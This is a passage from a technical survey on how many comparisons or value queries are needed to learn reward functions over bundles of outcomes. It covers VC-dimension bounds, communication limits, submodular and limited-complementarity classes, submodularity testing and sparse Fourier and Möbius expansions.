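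Cohen-Addad and colleagues also prove that a learner can find the best bundle in any list of permitted bundles with at most a constant times n² log² n comparisons, however large the additive values are. So when rewards are additive, finding the best bundle never takes exponentially many comparisons, although ranking the bundles sometimes does.

### Predicting most comparisons

A reward model can be useful without getting every pair right, but if nothing is known about the reward, a thousand answers are too few to predict even most comparisons. They cover at most 2,000 of the million bundles, so for more than 99% of pairs the learner has no answer about either bundle. If every ranking is equally likely, its predictions for those pairs will be right half the time.

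The VC dimension introduced earlier gives a general measure of this problem. A class shatters a list of questions if it can fit every possible pattern of answers to them. Basu and Echenique imagine Alice, who designs a questionnaire to support her theory of how people choose, and Bob, a sceptical journal editor who suspects that the theory shatters her questions. If the questionnaire is longer than the theory's VC dimension, Bob can be sure that some set of answers would have refuted the theory, whichever questions Alice picked.

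Assuming that more is never worse barely lowers the VC dimension. We can line up all the bundles of each size and ask someone to compare every bundle with the next in its line. These questions never form a loop, so the answers cannot contradict one another, and none of them can violate the assumption. With 20 outcomes, there are 1,048,555 such questions, only 20 fewer than the VC dimension with no assumptions.

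Basu and Echenique relate these numbers to sample size. Suppose a learner may be wrong about at most a share ε of future comparisons, and may miss that target with probability at most δ. If V is the VC dimension, the number of randomly drawn questions it needs is of the order of

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 20 outcomes, an error of 5% and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 490 comparisons if the reward is additive, and 21 million if the only assumption is that more is never worse. Both figures leave out a constant factor. The guarantee holds however the questions are drawn, so a favourable mix could need fewer.

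Basu and Echenique's main results are about bets on an uncertain state of the world. For expected utility with n possible states, the VC dimension is n. The Choquet model mentioned earlier requires only that a set of states never weighs less than a smaller set inside it, so its weights are mathematically the same as a reward model over bundles in which adding an outcome never lowers the reward. The Choquet model's VC dimension is at most 2^n + 1 and at least the number of sets that contain half of the states, which is 252 for ten states and 184,756 for 20.

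The proof of the lower bound uses one bet for each set containing half of the states. The person gains half a unit if the true state is in the set and loses half a unit if it is not. Under the Choquet model, the person accepts the bet when the set's weight is at least 1/2. None of these sets contains another, so each can have a weight of 1/2 if the person accepts its bet and 1/3 if the person refuses. With a weight of 0 for all smaller sets and 1 for all larger ones, the model fits any pattern of answers.

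Max-min expected utility is more flexible still. In this model, a person considers several probability distributions and judges each bet by the least favourable one. With three or more states, the VC dimension is infinite, so no amount of data guarantees good predictions. Basu and Echenique prove this by placing any number of bets along a curve so that, for any selection of them, a person who fits the model could accept exactly those bets and reject the rest. This construction requires payoffs that vary continuously. A reward over n yes-or-no outcomes always has a finite VC dimension because there are only finitely many bundles, although the dimension may be too large to be useful.

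Basu and Echenique read their results as an argument for restricting flexible models. For example, the max-min model has finite VC dimension if there is a limit on the number of distributions needed to describe a person's beliefs. They also warn against judging a model by its number of parameters, since some models with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension.

### Questions of any kind

The bounds so far assume that the learner asks only for comparisons, or for bets with yes-or-no answers. *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) proves a limit that applies to every kind of question, including value queries. In its setting, an auctioneer divides L items among bidders to maximize their total value, and each bidder knows only their own values. Guaranteeing the best division generally requires the bidders to reveal at least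 2^L − 1 numbers, as many as it takes to describe one bidder's values completely.

Accepting a worse division doesn't help much. With two bidders, selling all the items together to whoever values them most achieves at least half of the best possible total. Nisan and Segal show that to guarantee anything more than half, the bidders must send at least as many bits as there are bundles containing half the items. For 20 items that is 184,756 bits. For 40 items it is about 138 billion, which they estimate would take 164 years to type.

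The argument uses two bidders who value every bundle at either 0 or 1. Bundles with fewer than half of the items are worth 0, those with more than half are worth 1, and half-size bundles can be worth either. The second bidder values a half-size bundle at 1 exactly when the first values the remaining items at 0, so every division of the items between them has a total value of 1.

Now suppose that two different versions of the first bidder, each paired with a mirror-image partner, lead to exactly the same messages. If they swapped partners, the messages would stay the same, because each bidder responds only to their own values and to what the other has sent. The auctioneer would therefore divide the items the same way for both new pairs. But one of the new pairs could reach a total of 2, and any division that achieves this leaves the other pair with 0 when it could have had 1. So each version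 of the first bidder must lead to a different sequence of messages. With h half-size bundles there are 2^h versions, and telling them apart takes h bits.

This result is about making a choice, and it holds whatever questions are asked, but only when there is more than one person. Someone who knows their own favourite among a million bundles can identify it by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about which outcomes it contains. Finding one person's favourite takes many questions only when every question has to be a comparison.

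With two people, the number of questions needed can remain high whichever questions are asked. The proof for an auctioneer dividing items between two people also applies to choosing a single bundle for both, if one person likes every outcome and the other dislikes every outcome. Dividing the items then corresponds to choosing which outcomes to include, and the best bundle for the two together depends on details of both people's rewards.

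### Information and computing time

All these bounds count answers or messages, so they don't depend on computer speed. A faster computer can draw more conclusions from a thousand answers, but it cannot distinguish between two rewards that would have produced the same answers.

Many other limits in computer science assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis concerned deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of values for its yes-or-no variables. It held that the time required in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that an OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026. Szeider notes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that every lower bound that relied on the hypothesis now has a false premise. The counting bounds, the VC dimensions and Nisan and Segal's theorem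 never relied on it, so they still stand.

The refutation does affect a remark by Cohen-Addad and colleagues. They note that finding the best bundle under an additive reward takes few comparisons but, assuming the hypothesis, may take exponential computing time. Their bound on comparisons is unaffected, but the claim about computing time needs a different justification. This makes no practical difference for now, because Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

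Nisan and Segal argued in 2006 that communication was already a tighter constraint than computation in practice. Programs could find near-optimal allocations for thousands of items once they had the bids, but collecting a value for every bundle was hopeless with 40 items.

### Worst cases and actual people

A learner that stops ten answers short of the counting bound can identify at most one in 1,024 of the possible rankings, so the bound does not depend on a few awkward rankings. But nearly all of the possible rankings look random, and there is no reason to expect anyone's preferences to look that way. Nisan and Segal prove that communication can remain exponential on average when bidders' values follow certain probability distributions, but they do not claim that those distributions are realistic.

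Preferences that follow a short rule would take far fewer comparisons to learn, even if the rule involved many interactions. Suppose the rule fits into 100 characters of eight bits each. There are at most 2^800 such rules, so their VC dimension is at most 800. For an error of 5% with 99% confidence, the formula above gives about 16,000 random comparisons, apart from a constant factor. This number does not grow with the number of outcomes. Finding the rule could still be computationally hard, because a learner with no better method would have to search through all 2^800 candidates.

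A person's reward may also be close to a simple class without belonging to it. If an additive reward reproduces 97% of someone's choices, a few hundred answers may be enough to predict most of them, even though recovering the exact ranking would take millions. Worst-case proofs don't show how common such people are, or whether the remaining 3% of choices matter, for instance because they decide which bundle is best.

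## Proved results when complements are excluded or limited

Economists often assume that outcomes can be substitutes but not complements. This allows many more rewards than the additive class, and on its own it hardly narrows down the answers a person might give. A submodular reward can produce any ranking in which adding an outcome always makes a bundle strictly better, as in the earlier example with rewards of −1, −1/2, −1/4 and so on. Adding 1 to each of these gives 0, 1/2, 3/4 and so on without changing the ranking. With 20 outcomes, the VC dimension of submodular rewards is therefore still at least 1,048,555. XOS and subadditive rewards include the submodular ones, so their VC dimensions are at least as large.

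But under the rewards 0, 1/2, 3/4 and so on, no non-empty bundle has twice the reward of another, so a learner that confuses them makes only small mistakes. Nearly all the positive results for these classes depend on tolerating small mistakes, though they differ in how large a mistake counts as small.

### Values to within a factor

Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, set up this kind of learning for value queries. The learner sees randomly drawn bundles with their rewards and produces an estimate g. It succeeds if

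g(S) ≤ r(S) ≤ α g(S)

for at least a share 1 − ε of the bundles it might meet, and it must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Balcan and Harvey call this "probably mostly approximately correct" (PMAC) learning. "Probably" refers to δ, "mostly" to ε and "approximately" to the factor α. They prefer it to measuring average error because an average can't distinguish a moderate error on every bundle from a huge error on a few.

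For submodular rewards in which more is never worse, they achieve α = √n with about (n/ε) ln(1/δ) bundles, ignoring further logarithms. The method relies on a theorem that Michel Goemans and three co-authors proved in 2009. For every such reward, there are n weights, one for each outcome, with

r(S) ≤ √w(S) ≤ √n · r(S),

where w(S) is the total weight of the outcomes in S. For example, if each outcome is worth 1 and the reward is additive, every weight can be n. If every non-empty bundle is worth 1, every weight can be 1. Squaring the inequalities makes them linear in the weights, so a learner that knows the rewards of its sample can find suitable weights by linear programming.

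### Comparisons and landmarks

A learner that sees only comparisons has no values to square, but the weights are still useful. If T is worth more than √n times as much as S, the theorem implies that w(T) is larger than w(S). An additive rule can therefore order every such pair correctly, even though the reward itself is not additive. The rule is hard to find because answers about closely matched bundles may contradict it, and comparisons don't show which bundles those are.

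Balcan and colleagues get round this with landmarks, which are sampled bundles that the learner sorts from worst to best. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a large random sample of bundles. Set aside (2/ε) ln(1/(εδ)) of them as landmarks, and sort these by asking for comparisons.
2. Use further comparisons to find where each remaining bundle belongs among the landmarks.
3. For each pair of landmarks, ignore the sampled bundles that fall between the two. Look for one number per outcome and a threshold such that every bundle below the lower landmark adds up to less than the threshold, and every bundle above the higher landmark adds up to more. Keep the pair if such numbers exist.
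4. Discard a pair if another kept pair lies within its range.
5. To compare two new bundles S and T, look for a kept pair whose numbers put S below its threshold and T above it. If there is one, predict that T is better. Otherwise predict S.

If the higher of two landmarks is worth more than √n times the lower one, every bundle above the higher landmark is worth more than √n times every bundle below the lower one, so the weights from Goemans's theorem meet the third step's requirement. The learner doesn't know which landmarks are that far apart, so it tries every pair and keeps those that work.

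Suppose there are 16 outcomes, so √n is 4, and five landmarks are worth 1, 2, 5, 9 and 30. Pairs that differ by a factor of more than 4 must pass the third step: 1 and 5, 1 and 9, 1 and 30, 2 and 9, 2 and 30, and 5 and 30. If no closer pair passes, the fourth step leaves 1 and 5, 2 and 9, and 5 and 30.

Two new bundles worth 1.5 and 10 show why the wider pairs must be dropped. Both lie between the landmarks worth 1 and 30, and the rule for that pair ignored all sampled bundles in that range, so it could easily order them wrongly. The landmarks worth 2 and 9 lie between the new bundles, so the rule for that pair will probably order them correctly.

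Bundles worth 1.5 and 7 also differ by a factor of more than 4, but the only landmarks between them are worth 2 and 5, which are too close together to guarantee a rule. More landmarks make such cases rarer. The proof orders the bundles by reward, splits them into slices that each have probability ε, and uses enough landmarks that, with high probability, every slice contains at least one.

### The number of comparisons

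Balcan and colleagues give the number of sampled bundles needed, which is about n/ε³ up to logarithms. The number of comparisons depends on the second and third steps. For an error of 5% and 99% confidence, the learner needs 304 landmarks, which merge sort can order with at most 2,225 comparisons. The learner can then place any other bundle with at most nine comparisons, by comparing it with the middle landmark, then with the middle of the remaining half, and repeating. The total is about nine comparisons per sampled bundle, so it also grows as n/ε³ up to logarithms. Comparing each bundle with every landmark would take 304 comparisons per bundle, and the total would grow as n/ε⁴.

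The logarithmic factors are large. With 100 outcomes and an error of 5%, n/ε³ is 800,000, but the full expression in the proof gives about 2.7 billion bundles and 24 billion comparisons, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. With 20 outcomes, it gives about 540 million bundles, over 500 times as many as exist. The result therefore shows that the number of comparisons need not grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, but it doesn't help in planning a survey. Balcan and colleagues report no experiments, so the method may need far fewer comparisons in practice.

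Balcan and Harvey's bound for learning from values grows only as n/ε, so at an error of 5%, switching to comparisons multiplies the leading term by 400. The landmark method also assumes that people never make mistakes. It further assumes that the learner can choose which of the sampled bundles to compare, so the theorem does not apply directly to a fixed dataset of random pairs, the usual starting point for training a reward model.

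### Separations for each class

The same algorithm works for any class of rewards that can be approximated by some power of an additive function. How close the approximation is determines the separation, the factor by which two rewards must differ before ranking them wrongly counts as a mistake. The table assumes that adding outcomes to a bundle never lowers its reward, and its sample sizes omit logarithmic factors.

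| Class of rewards | Separation | Bundles sampled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 1 | n/ε² |
| Submodular with curvature κ | the smaller of √n and 1/(1 − κ) | n/ε³ |
| Submodular | √n | n/ε³ |
| XOS | a constant times √n | n/ε³ |
| Subadditive | √n log n | n/ε³ |
| XOS, maximum of R additive rewards | about R^ξ, for any ξ above 0 | n^(1/ξ)/ε³ |
| Coverage | 1 + ε | n³/ε⁵ |

A separation of 1 means that every mistake counts. Balcan and colleagues also achieve this separation when interactions involve at most k outcomes, with a sample size that grows as n^k/ε². At this separation, the learner needs rules only for neighbouring landmarks, which reduces the sample size by a factor of 1/ε.

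With n = 100 outcomes, a separation of √n is a factor of 10. If one bundle is worth 10, the guarantee applies to comparisons with bundles worth at least 100 or at most 1. The learner may be wrong on every comparison with a bundle worth between 1 and 100.

How useful this guarantee is depends on the bundles people compare. Suppose each of the 100 outcomes is worth 1, the reward is additive, and each outcome has a 50% chance of being in a bundle, independently of the others. A typical bundle then contains about 50 outcomes, and fewer than one in 10^16 contain ten or fewer. Almost no two bundles differ in value by a factor of 10, so a learner that guessed every answer would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee is more useful when some bundles are nearly worthless and others are very good, but people can usually judge those pairs without a model.

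Some of the other rows have much better guarantees. A coverage reward is the total weight of everything that at least one outcome in the bundle covers, such as the area that a set of sensors can monitor. With coverage rewards, a learner can predict comparisons between bundles almost without separation. For XOS rewards that are the maximum of only a few additive rewards, a smaller ξ lowers the separation but requires more data. With ten additive rewards, setting ξ to 1/2 gives a separation of about 3.2 with a sample that grows as n², and setting it to 1/3 gives about 2.2 with a sample that grows as n³.

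### Curvature

Curvature measures how far a submodular reward is from being additive. Under a submodular reward, an outcome adds most to an empty bundle and least to a bundle that already contains every other outcome. For each outcome, we divide the smallest contribution by the largest. The curvature κ is 1 minus the lowest of these ratios. It is 0 for an additive reward, and 1 if some outcome adds nothing when it is added last.

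The separation of 1/(1 − κ) follows because the reward of a bundle is at most the sum of its single-outcome rewards and at least 1 − κ times that sum. If every outcome keeps at least 80% of its value when added last, κ is at most 0.2 and the separation is at most 1.25. If every outcome keeps at least half, the separation is at most 2. With 100 outcomes, the curvature bound improves on the factor of 10 whenever every outcome keeps more than a tenth of its value.

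Balcan and colleagues also prove that no learner with a polynomial sample can always achieve a separation below

n^(1/3) / (c κ log n + (1 − κ) n^(1/3)),

where c is a constant. For any fixed curvature below 1, this expression approaches 1/(1 − κ) as n grows, so their algorithm is essentially as good as possible for large n.

Someone who assumes that a reward over n outcomes is submodular can calculate its curvature from 2n + 1 value queries: one for each single outcome, one for each bundle missing exactly one outcome, and one for the full bundle. For 100 outcomes, that is 201 queries. Comparisons can't replace these queries, because an additive reward has zero curvature and its square root has positive curvature, yet both give the same ranking of bundles.

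### Why a small factor is out of reach

Balcan and Harvey prove that no method can guarantee a factor much below n^(1/3) for all submodular rewards with a polynomial number of samples. Their proof uses matroids, which generalize linear independence. Every matroid has a rank function, which is submodular. A simple type of rank function counts the outcomes in a bundle but caps how many can count from certain groups. For example, a group of ten outcomes with a cap of three is worth 3 instead of 10.

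If the groups don't overlap, we can choose which ones to cap without affecting the others. But 100 outcomes form at most 100 separate groups, so a learner could check them all. Allowing overlap makes many more groups possible, but then capping some may also reduce the value of others. In one well-known family of matroids with huge numbers of groups, capping a group lowers its value by only 1.

Balcan and Harvey compromise by using groups of n^(1/3) outcomes that overlap so little that any small collection of them covers nearly as many outcomes as separate groups would. After correcting for the remaining overlap, they can cap the value of any selection of groups without affecting the rest. The number of groups grows faster than any fixed power of n. Capping a group reduces its value from n^(1/3) to a multiple of the logarithm of the number of groups.

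Balcan and colleagues apply this construction to comparisons. Suppose the learner meets only these groups, and a coin toss decides whether each one has a cap. After any polynomial number of samples, the learner still hasn't seen nearly all the groups, and it can't infer anything about them from the ones it has seen. In about half of all pairs, one group has a cap and the other does not. The learner can only guess which one has the cap, so on average it gets about a quarter of all pairs wrong.

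Asking for values instead of comparisons would not help, because Balcan and Harvey's bound holds even if the learner can choose which bundles to ask about and knows how often each one will come up.

This result is asymptotic and gives no useful bound for ordinary numbers of outcomes. The ratio between the two values is n^(1/3) divided by eight times the logarithm of the number of groups. If the learner has as many training bundles as outcomes, the ratio in Balcan and colleagues' proof exceeds 1 only when there are millions of outcomes. For 100 outcomes, the construction does not rule out a separation much smaller than 10.

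For XOS rewards, a similar construction gives a lower bound of √n/log n, which matches the algorithm up to logarithmic factors. For submodular rewards, Balcan and colleagues left open the gap between n^(1/3) and √n in 2016, and noted that it was open for values too. Palit and Yoshida (2026) briefly review the work on learning submodular rewards in *Submodularity Is Barely Testable*, a paper on a different problem, and mention no improvement on either bound.

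### Bundles drawn at random

Bundles whose rewards are hard to learn are rare. Balcan and Harvey prove that, for any matroid's rank function, almost all bundles of a given size have nearly the same reward. More generally, if each outcome is included in a bundle independently at random and never adds more than 1 to the reward, submodular rewards cluster around their average, and a very simple algorithm can estimate them to within a constant factor.

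Learning values to within a constant factor may not help much in predicting comparisons. If nearly all bundles are worth between 40 and 60, a learner that answers 40 every time is within a factor of 1.5 for nearly all of them, but its answers don't show which of two bundles is better.

Balcan and colleagues therefore consider absolute differences in reward, assuming every bundle is equally likely. They scale the reward to lie between 0 and 1 and count a mistake only if the two bundles' rewards differ by more than a chosen β. A submodular reward is close, on average, to one whose interactions have limited order, so the learner can use the landmark algorithm with a separate number for each group of outcomes up to that order. For fixed β and ε, the sample size grows as a power of n. A similar result holds for XOS rewards.

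But the power is enormous. For a β of 0.1, an error of 5% and 99% confidence, the formula puts the highest order in the hundreds of thousands. With fewer outcomes than that, the learner would have to allow interactions of every order, so the theorem doesn't reduce the number of comparisons needed. The sample again grows more slowly with n when the learner sees values instead of comparisons. Balcan and colleagues cite a method that estimates submodular rewards from the values of random bundles with a sample proportional to log n, although the sample it needs still grows steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

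### Choosing which bundles to ask about

A learner that can construct its own questions needs few comparisons if the reward takes few distinct values. If a submodular reward is always 0 or 1 and adding outcomes never lowers it, a bundle is worth 1 exactly when it contains at least one outcome from some list. Comparing each outcome with the empty bundle reveals the list, and Balcan and colleagues show that 3n/2 comparisons are enough. With values from 0 to k, the number of comparisons grows as n raised to an exponent proportional to k. Allowing a separation of α divides that exponent by α.

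For larger classes, even well-chosen questions can leave large errors in the worst case. *Active Value Querying to Minimize Additive Error in Subadditive Set Function Learning* (Černý, Úradník and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that any deterministic method using a polynomial number of value queries must, for some subadditive rewards, be wrong about some bundle by a factor of nearly n.

One study considers a small number of outcomes and a fixed budget of value queries. The learner uses the answers so far to calculate the highest and lowest reward that each remaining bundle could have. Suppose A, B and C are worth 4, 5 and 6 on their own, and all three together are worth 10. If the reward is subadditive, A with B can be worth at most 4 + 5 = 9. It must be worth at least 10 − 6 = 4, because C can add at most 6 to reach the total of 10. If adding an outcome never lowers the reward, A with B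 must also be worth at least as much as B alone, so the range is 5 to 9. The learner looks for the questions that will most reduce the total width of these ranges.

Černý and colleagues tested several ways to choose questions on artificial rewards with five or ten outcomes. Their methods assume that the learner can sample rewards from the population it expects to meet. A greedy method picks questions one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the expected total. With five outcomes, it did almost as well as the best possible fixed list. Reinforcement learning, which adapts each question to the previous answers, did slightly better with five outcomes and worse with ten. Random questions also worked reasonably well, which suggests that these rewards were fairly regular.

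In a separate test on coverage rewards with ten outcomes, the greedy method's upper and lower limits differed by a factor of at most 2.23 on average, compared with 2.28 for an earlier method with the same budget. Both figures are below the theoretical factor of √10 (about 3.2), which was pessimistic for these rewards. The greedy calculation took one minute with five outcomes and 20 hours with ten, so it would be impractical for 20 outcomes. It also needs actual reward values, because it computes its limits by adding and subtracting them.

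### Allowing some complements

A reward falls outside every class in the table if even one pair of outcomes is complementary, meaning the two are worth more together than the sum of their separate rewards. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to allow a few complements without allowing them all.

*Capturing Complementarity in Set Functions by Going Beyond Submodularity/Subadditivity* (Chen, Teng and Zhang, 2018) compares two measures of how much complementarity a reward contains. The older is the supermodular degree. Outcome A depends positively on outcome B if, in some context, the presence of B increases what A adds to the reward. The supermodular degree is the largest number of outcomes that any single outcome depends on positively.

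Their own measure, the supermodular width, is the size of the largest group of outcomes that, in some context, makes another outcome add more value than it would with only part of the group present.

| Reward | Degree | Width |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any submodular reward | 0 | 0 |
| A pen is useful only with paper | 1 | 1 |
| A safe needs two keys | 2 | 2 |
| Any two or more of n items are worth 1, fewer are worth 0 | n − 1 | 1 |

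In the last row, each item can help every other, so the degree is as high as possible. But any one other item provides all the help an item can get, so the width is only 1. Chen and colleagues prove that the width never exceeds the degree, so limiting the width is the less restrictive assumption.

Zhang (2019), in *Learning Set Functions with Limited Complementarity*, extends Balcan and Harvey's results to rewards of width at most d. The learner sees the values of random bundles, and chance decides independently whether each outcome is included. More is never worse, no outcome ever adds more than 1, and the smallest reward above zero is 1. Zhang's algorithm estimates the reward to within a factor of order (d + 1)² ln(1/ε), using

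10n² ln(1/δ) + 10(d + 1) n^(d+1) ln(n/δ)/ε

bundles. The second term pays for learning which bundles are worthless. If a reward has width d, a bundle is worthless exactly when every group of at most d + 1 outcomes inside it is worthless. Whenever the learner sees a worthless bundle, it adds all these small groups to a list. It predicts that a new bundle is worthless if all of the bundle's small groups are on the list.

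If the average reward is high enough, worthless bundles are so rare that the learner can skip this step. It then needs only the first term, and the factor improves to 20.

For 100 outcomes, an error of 5%, 99% confidence and a width of 1, the formula gives about 37 million bundles. With 20 outcomes it gives 1.2 million, slightly more than the number of possible bundles. Raising the width to 2 increases the figure for 100 outcomes to about 5.5 billion.

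The predictions are also crude. At a width of 1 and an error of 5%, the algorithm switches to its high-reward estimate only if the sample average is about 12,000 or more. Rewards cannot exceed the number of outcomes, so with 100 outcomes the switch never happens, and the algorithm predicts 0 or 1 for every bundle. Even when it switches, it predicts the same number for all bundles. Zhang's theorem is therefore about approximating values and does not give a useful rule for comparing two good bundles.

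The part about worthless bundles does carry over to comparisons. A learner can find out whether a bundle is worthless by asking whether the person prefers it to the empty bundle, provided people report ties reliably.

Zhang also proves that the n^(d+1) term is almost unavoidable. Suppose that every bundle with d or fewer outcomes is worth 0, and a coin toss decides whether each bundle of exactly d + 1 outcomes is worth 0 or 1. A larger bundle is worth 1 if it contains a bundle of size d + 1 that is worth 1. For a width of 1, a coin toss decides for each pair whether the two outcomes work together. If random bundles contain d + 1 outcomes on average, each one reveals only a few coin tosses, so for small enough ε the learner needs at least n^(d+0.99) samples, up to a constant. The learner gets no more information from a comparison than from the values of both bundles, so the number of random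 comparisons needed grows at least as fast.

This is also roughly the number of free parameters in a model with interactions up to order d + 1. Limiting the width allows higher-order interactions, as in the example of any two items, but it does not make the necessary pairs or triples easier to find.

Zhang also ran simulations with 1,000 outcomes, using a related measure of complementarity. Even when up to 16 outcomes could be complements as a group, most random bundles had rewards between 6 and 14. Zhang takes this as a sign that the algorithm would do well in practice. The result supports the claim that one number can approximate most rewards, but the rewards were artificial, and the simulations did not test whether a learner could tell bundles worth 6 from those worth 14.

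### Checking the restriction

A learner can impose submodularity, for example with a neural network built to be submodular, but the guarantees above hold only if the person's reward is submodular. A simple test is to pick random contexts and random pairs of outcomes, measure the interactions with value queries, and reject submodularity if any interaction is positive. In 2010, C. Seshadhri and Jan Vondrák showed that on the order of 2^(c√n log n) queries, for some constant c, are enough for this test to detect any reward that is far from submodular, meaning that at least a fixed share of its values would have to change to make it submodular.

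Palit and Yoshida prove that no test can do much better. Any test that detects rewards at a small enough fixed distance must make at least 2^(√n/5) value queries when n is large, even if each query can depend on earlier answers and the test can be wrong a third of the time.

The proof uses two families of rewards that differ in the interaction between two special outcomes. In certain hidden contexts, this interaction is −2^−n in one family and +2^−n in the other. Everywhere else, both families satisfy the conditions for submodularity. Random numbers hide the difference, so no single answer reveals which family a reward belongs to. A test has to find one of the hidden contexts, and the probability that it does so with q queries is at most q²/2^m, where m is about √(n/2).

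Correcting one positive interaction would create new ones unless other values changed too, and these changes would spread to still more values. A large share of the values would therefore have to change, even though the hidden contexts are rare.

The bound, 2^(√n/5), is only 4 for 100 outcomes and reaches a million at about 10,000. Palit and Yoshida also note that the hard rewards can be made submodular by changing a quarter of their values by just 2^(1−n). Such a change would affect a prediction only when two bundles were almost exactly tied.

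Testing whether a reward's values are close, on average, to those of a submodular function takes far fewer value queries. For rewards between 0 and 1, Palit and Yoshida cite tests by Eric Blais and Abhinav Bommireddi in which the number of queries depends on the permitted error but not on the number of outcomes. This kind of closeness is usually the more relevant one for predicting comparisons between random bundles.

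A reward model can be accurate on average and still miss a valuable group of complements. Suppose ten outcomes add 1 to the reward when all of them are present and nothing otherwise. Only one random bundle in 1,024 contains all ten, so ignoring the effect changes the average reward by about 0.001. A test based on random bundles could easily classify this reward as nearly submodular, even though the ten outcomes may be what the person wants most.

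All these tests need values. If adding an outcome always makes a bundle better, no test can work from comparisons alone, because every such ranking is consistent with some submodular reward. A learner can still check how well its predictions match comparisons it did not use for training. A thousand such comparisons, chosen at random, are enough to estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence. This works whether or not the reward is submodular, but the estimate applies only to pairs drawn in the same way.

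## Proved results when only small groups of outcomes interact

Balcan and colleagues limit each interaction to at most k outcomes, but allow it to be positive or negative and of any strength. They introduce this restriction with the example of a stamp collector, who may value a complete series far more than the sum of its stamps' individual values. No submodular, XOS or subadditive reward can express this preference, but a reward with an interaction term for the series can.

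### A cap on the size of the groups

A reward of this kind is a weighted sum of the yes-or-no features described earlier. Each group of up to k outcomes has one feature, and its weight is the group's interaction term. There are at most about n^k features.

The separations in the previous section arose because an additive function could only approximate the reward. In this section, the weighted sum equals the reward, so the learner needs no separation.

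Balcan and colleagues give the sample size for this result as n^k/ε² in their summary table, but as n^k/ε³ in the section about these rewards. For 20 outcomes that interact in pairs and an error of 5%, the formulas give 160,000 and 3.2 million bundles, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof in their appendix supports the smaller figure.

The general algorithm looks for a linear rule for every pair of its m landmarks, where m is about 1/ε. This gives about m² rules, so each can have an error of only ε/m² if the total is to stay below ε. That accuracy takes about n^k × m²/ε bundles, or n^k/ε³. With no separation, only the m − 1 pairs of neighbouring landmarks need rules. Each rule can then have an error of ε/m, and the sample falls to n^k × m/ε bundles, or n^k/ε². The n^k/ε³ figure appears to be carried over from the general bound.

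A learner can do better still without landmarks. The difference in reward between two bundles is also a weighted sum, so one set of weights can account for all the answers. In *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings*, Bigot, Fargier and colleagues (2012) turn each answer into a linear inequality and use linear programming to find weights that satisfy them all. They prove that this takes on the order of (2^k n^(k+1)/ε) ln(1/ε) random comparisons, plus a term for the confidence level. Apart from the logarithm, this number grows only as 1/ε. The learner can also use comparisons that someone else has already collected.

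Their bound is looser than necessary in its dependence on n. For pairs among 20 outcomes, their proof allows for 801 numbers because it counts every way a pair can turn out (both, neither, or only one), but only 210 of these can vary independently. Leaving out a constant factor, the formula used earlier for random comparisons gives about 4,300 comparisons for a VC dimension of 210, with an error of 5% and 99% confidence. The same calculation for triples gives about 27,000.

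This is still a lot to ask of one person. Bigot and colleagues suggest that a session with a customer should last at most 20 minutes, which is enough for 120 answers at ten seconds each. By the same formula, even an additive reward needs about 490 answers.

A cap of k outcomes per interaction is at least easier to check than submodularity. If the comparison answers contain no mistakes but no set of weights satisfies all the resulting inequalities, then some interaction involves more than k outcomes.

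### A few interactions of any size

A cap on group size allows a term for every small group, although most may not interact, and excludes every larger group. The alternative is to allow groups of any size but only a few non-zero terms. The learner then has to identify those terms.

How many terms are non-zero depends on how we write the reward. The Möbius expansion introduced earlier adds up the terms of all groups inside the bundle. The Fourier expansion uses every group for every bundle, with a sign that depends on how many of the group's members the bundle contains:

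r(S) = the sum of c(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T| over every group T,

where |S ∩ T| is the number of outcomes that S and T share. The coefficient c(T) is the average of (−1)^|S ∩ T| r(S) over all 2^n bundles.

*Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tablet, a laptop and a tablet pen. The tablet adds nothing for someone who has the laptop but no pen, and the pen is worth more with the tablet.

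| Group | Reward | Möbius term | Fourier coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Tablet | 2 | 2 | −0.75 |
| Laptop | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Pen | 1 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Tablet, laptop | 2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Tablet, pen | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Laptop, pen | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The Möbius terms directly show which items are substitutes (−2) and which are complements (1). The Fourier coefficients describe averages over all bundles. For example, the tablet's −0.75 means that adding the tablet raises the reward by 1.5 on average.

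Wendler and colleagues mainly use a third expansion, which has a term for each group that shares at least one outcome with the bundle. All three expansions describe the same rewards if the only restriction is a cap on group size, but they can differ greatly if the number of terms is restricted. The table counts the non-zero terms, excluding constants, for three rewards over 20 outcomes.

| The bundle is worth 1 if it contains | Möbius | Overlap | Fourier |
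| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all 20 outcomes | 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 |
| at least one outcome | 1,048,575 | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| an odd number of outcomes | 1,048,575 | 1,048,575 | 1 |

The first two rewards are extreme cases of complements and substitutes, but probably no one cares whether the number of outcomes is odd. In an auction test, Wendler and colleagues needed half as many terms with the overlap expansion as with the Fourier expansion.

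Their method finds a reward with k non-zero terms using at most

nk − k log2 k + k

value queries, where k is now the number of terms and no longer the size of a group. A reward over 20 outcomes with 20 single values and ten interactions has 30 terms, so 482 queries are enough. A learner that knew in advance which 30 terms to include would need only 30.

For Möbius terms, the method can start with the bundle of all n outcomes, whose reward is the sum of all the terms. Removing A from the bundle removes every term that involves A. The reward of the smaller bundle is the total of the terms without A, and the difference between the two rewards is the total of the terms with A. The learner then splits both totals by whether the terms involve B, then C, and so on. If a total is zero, the learner assumes that all the terms in it are zero and stops splitting it. With 20 outcomes, a zero total for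 the terms that involve both A and B eliminates 262,144 groups. At most k totals are non-zero at any stage, which limits the number of queries.

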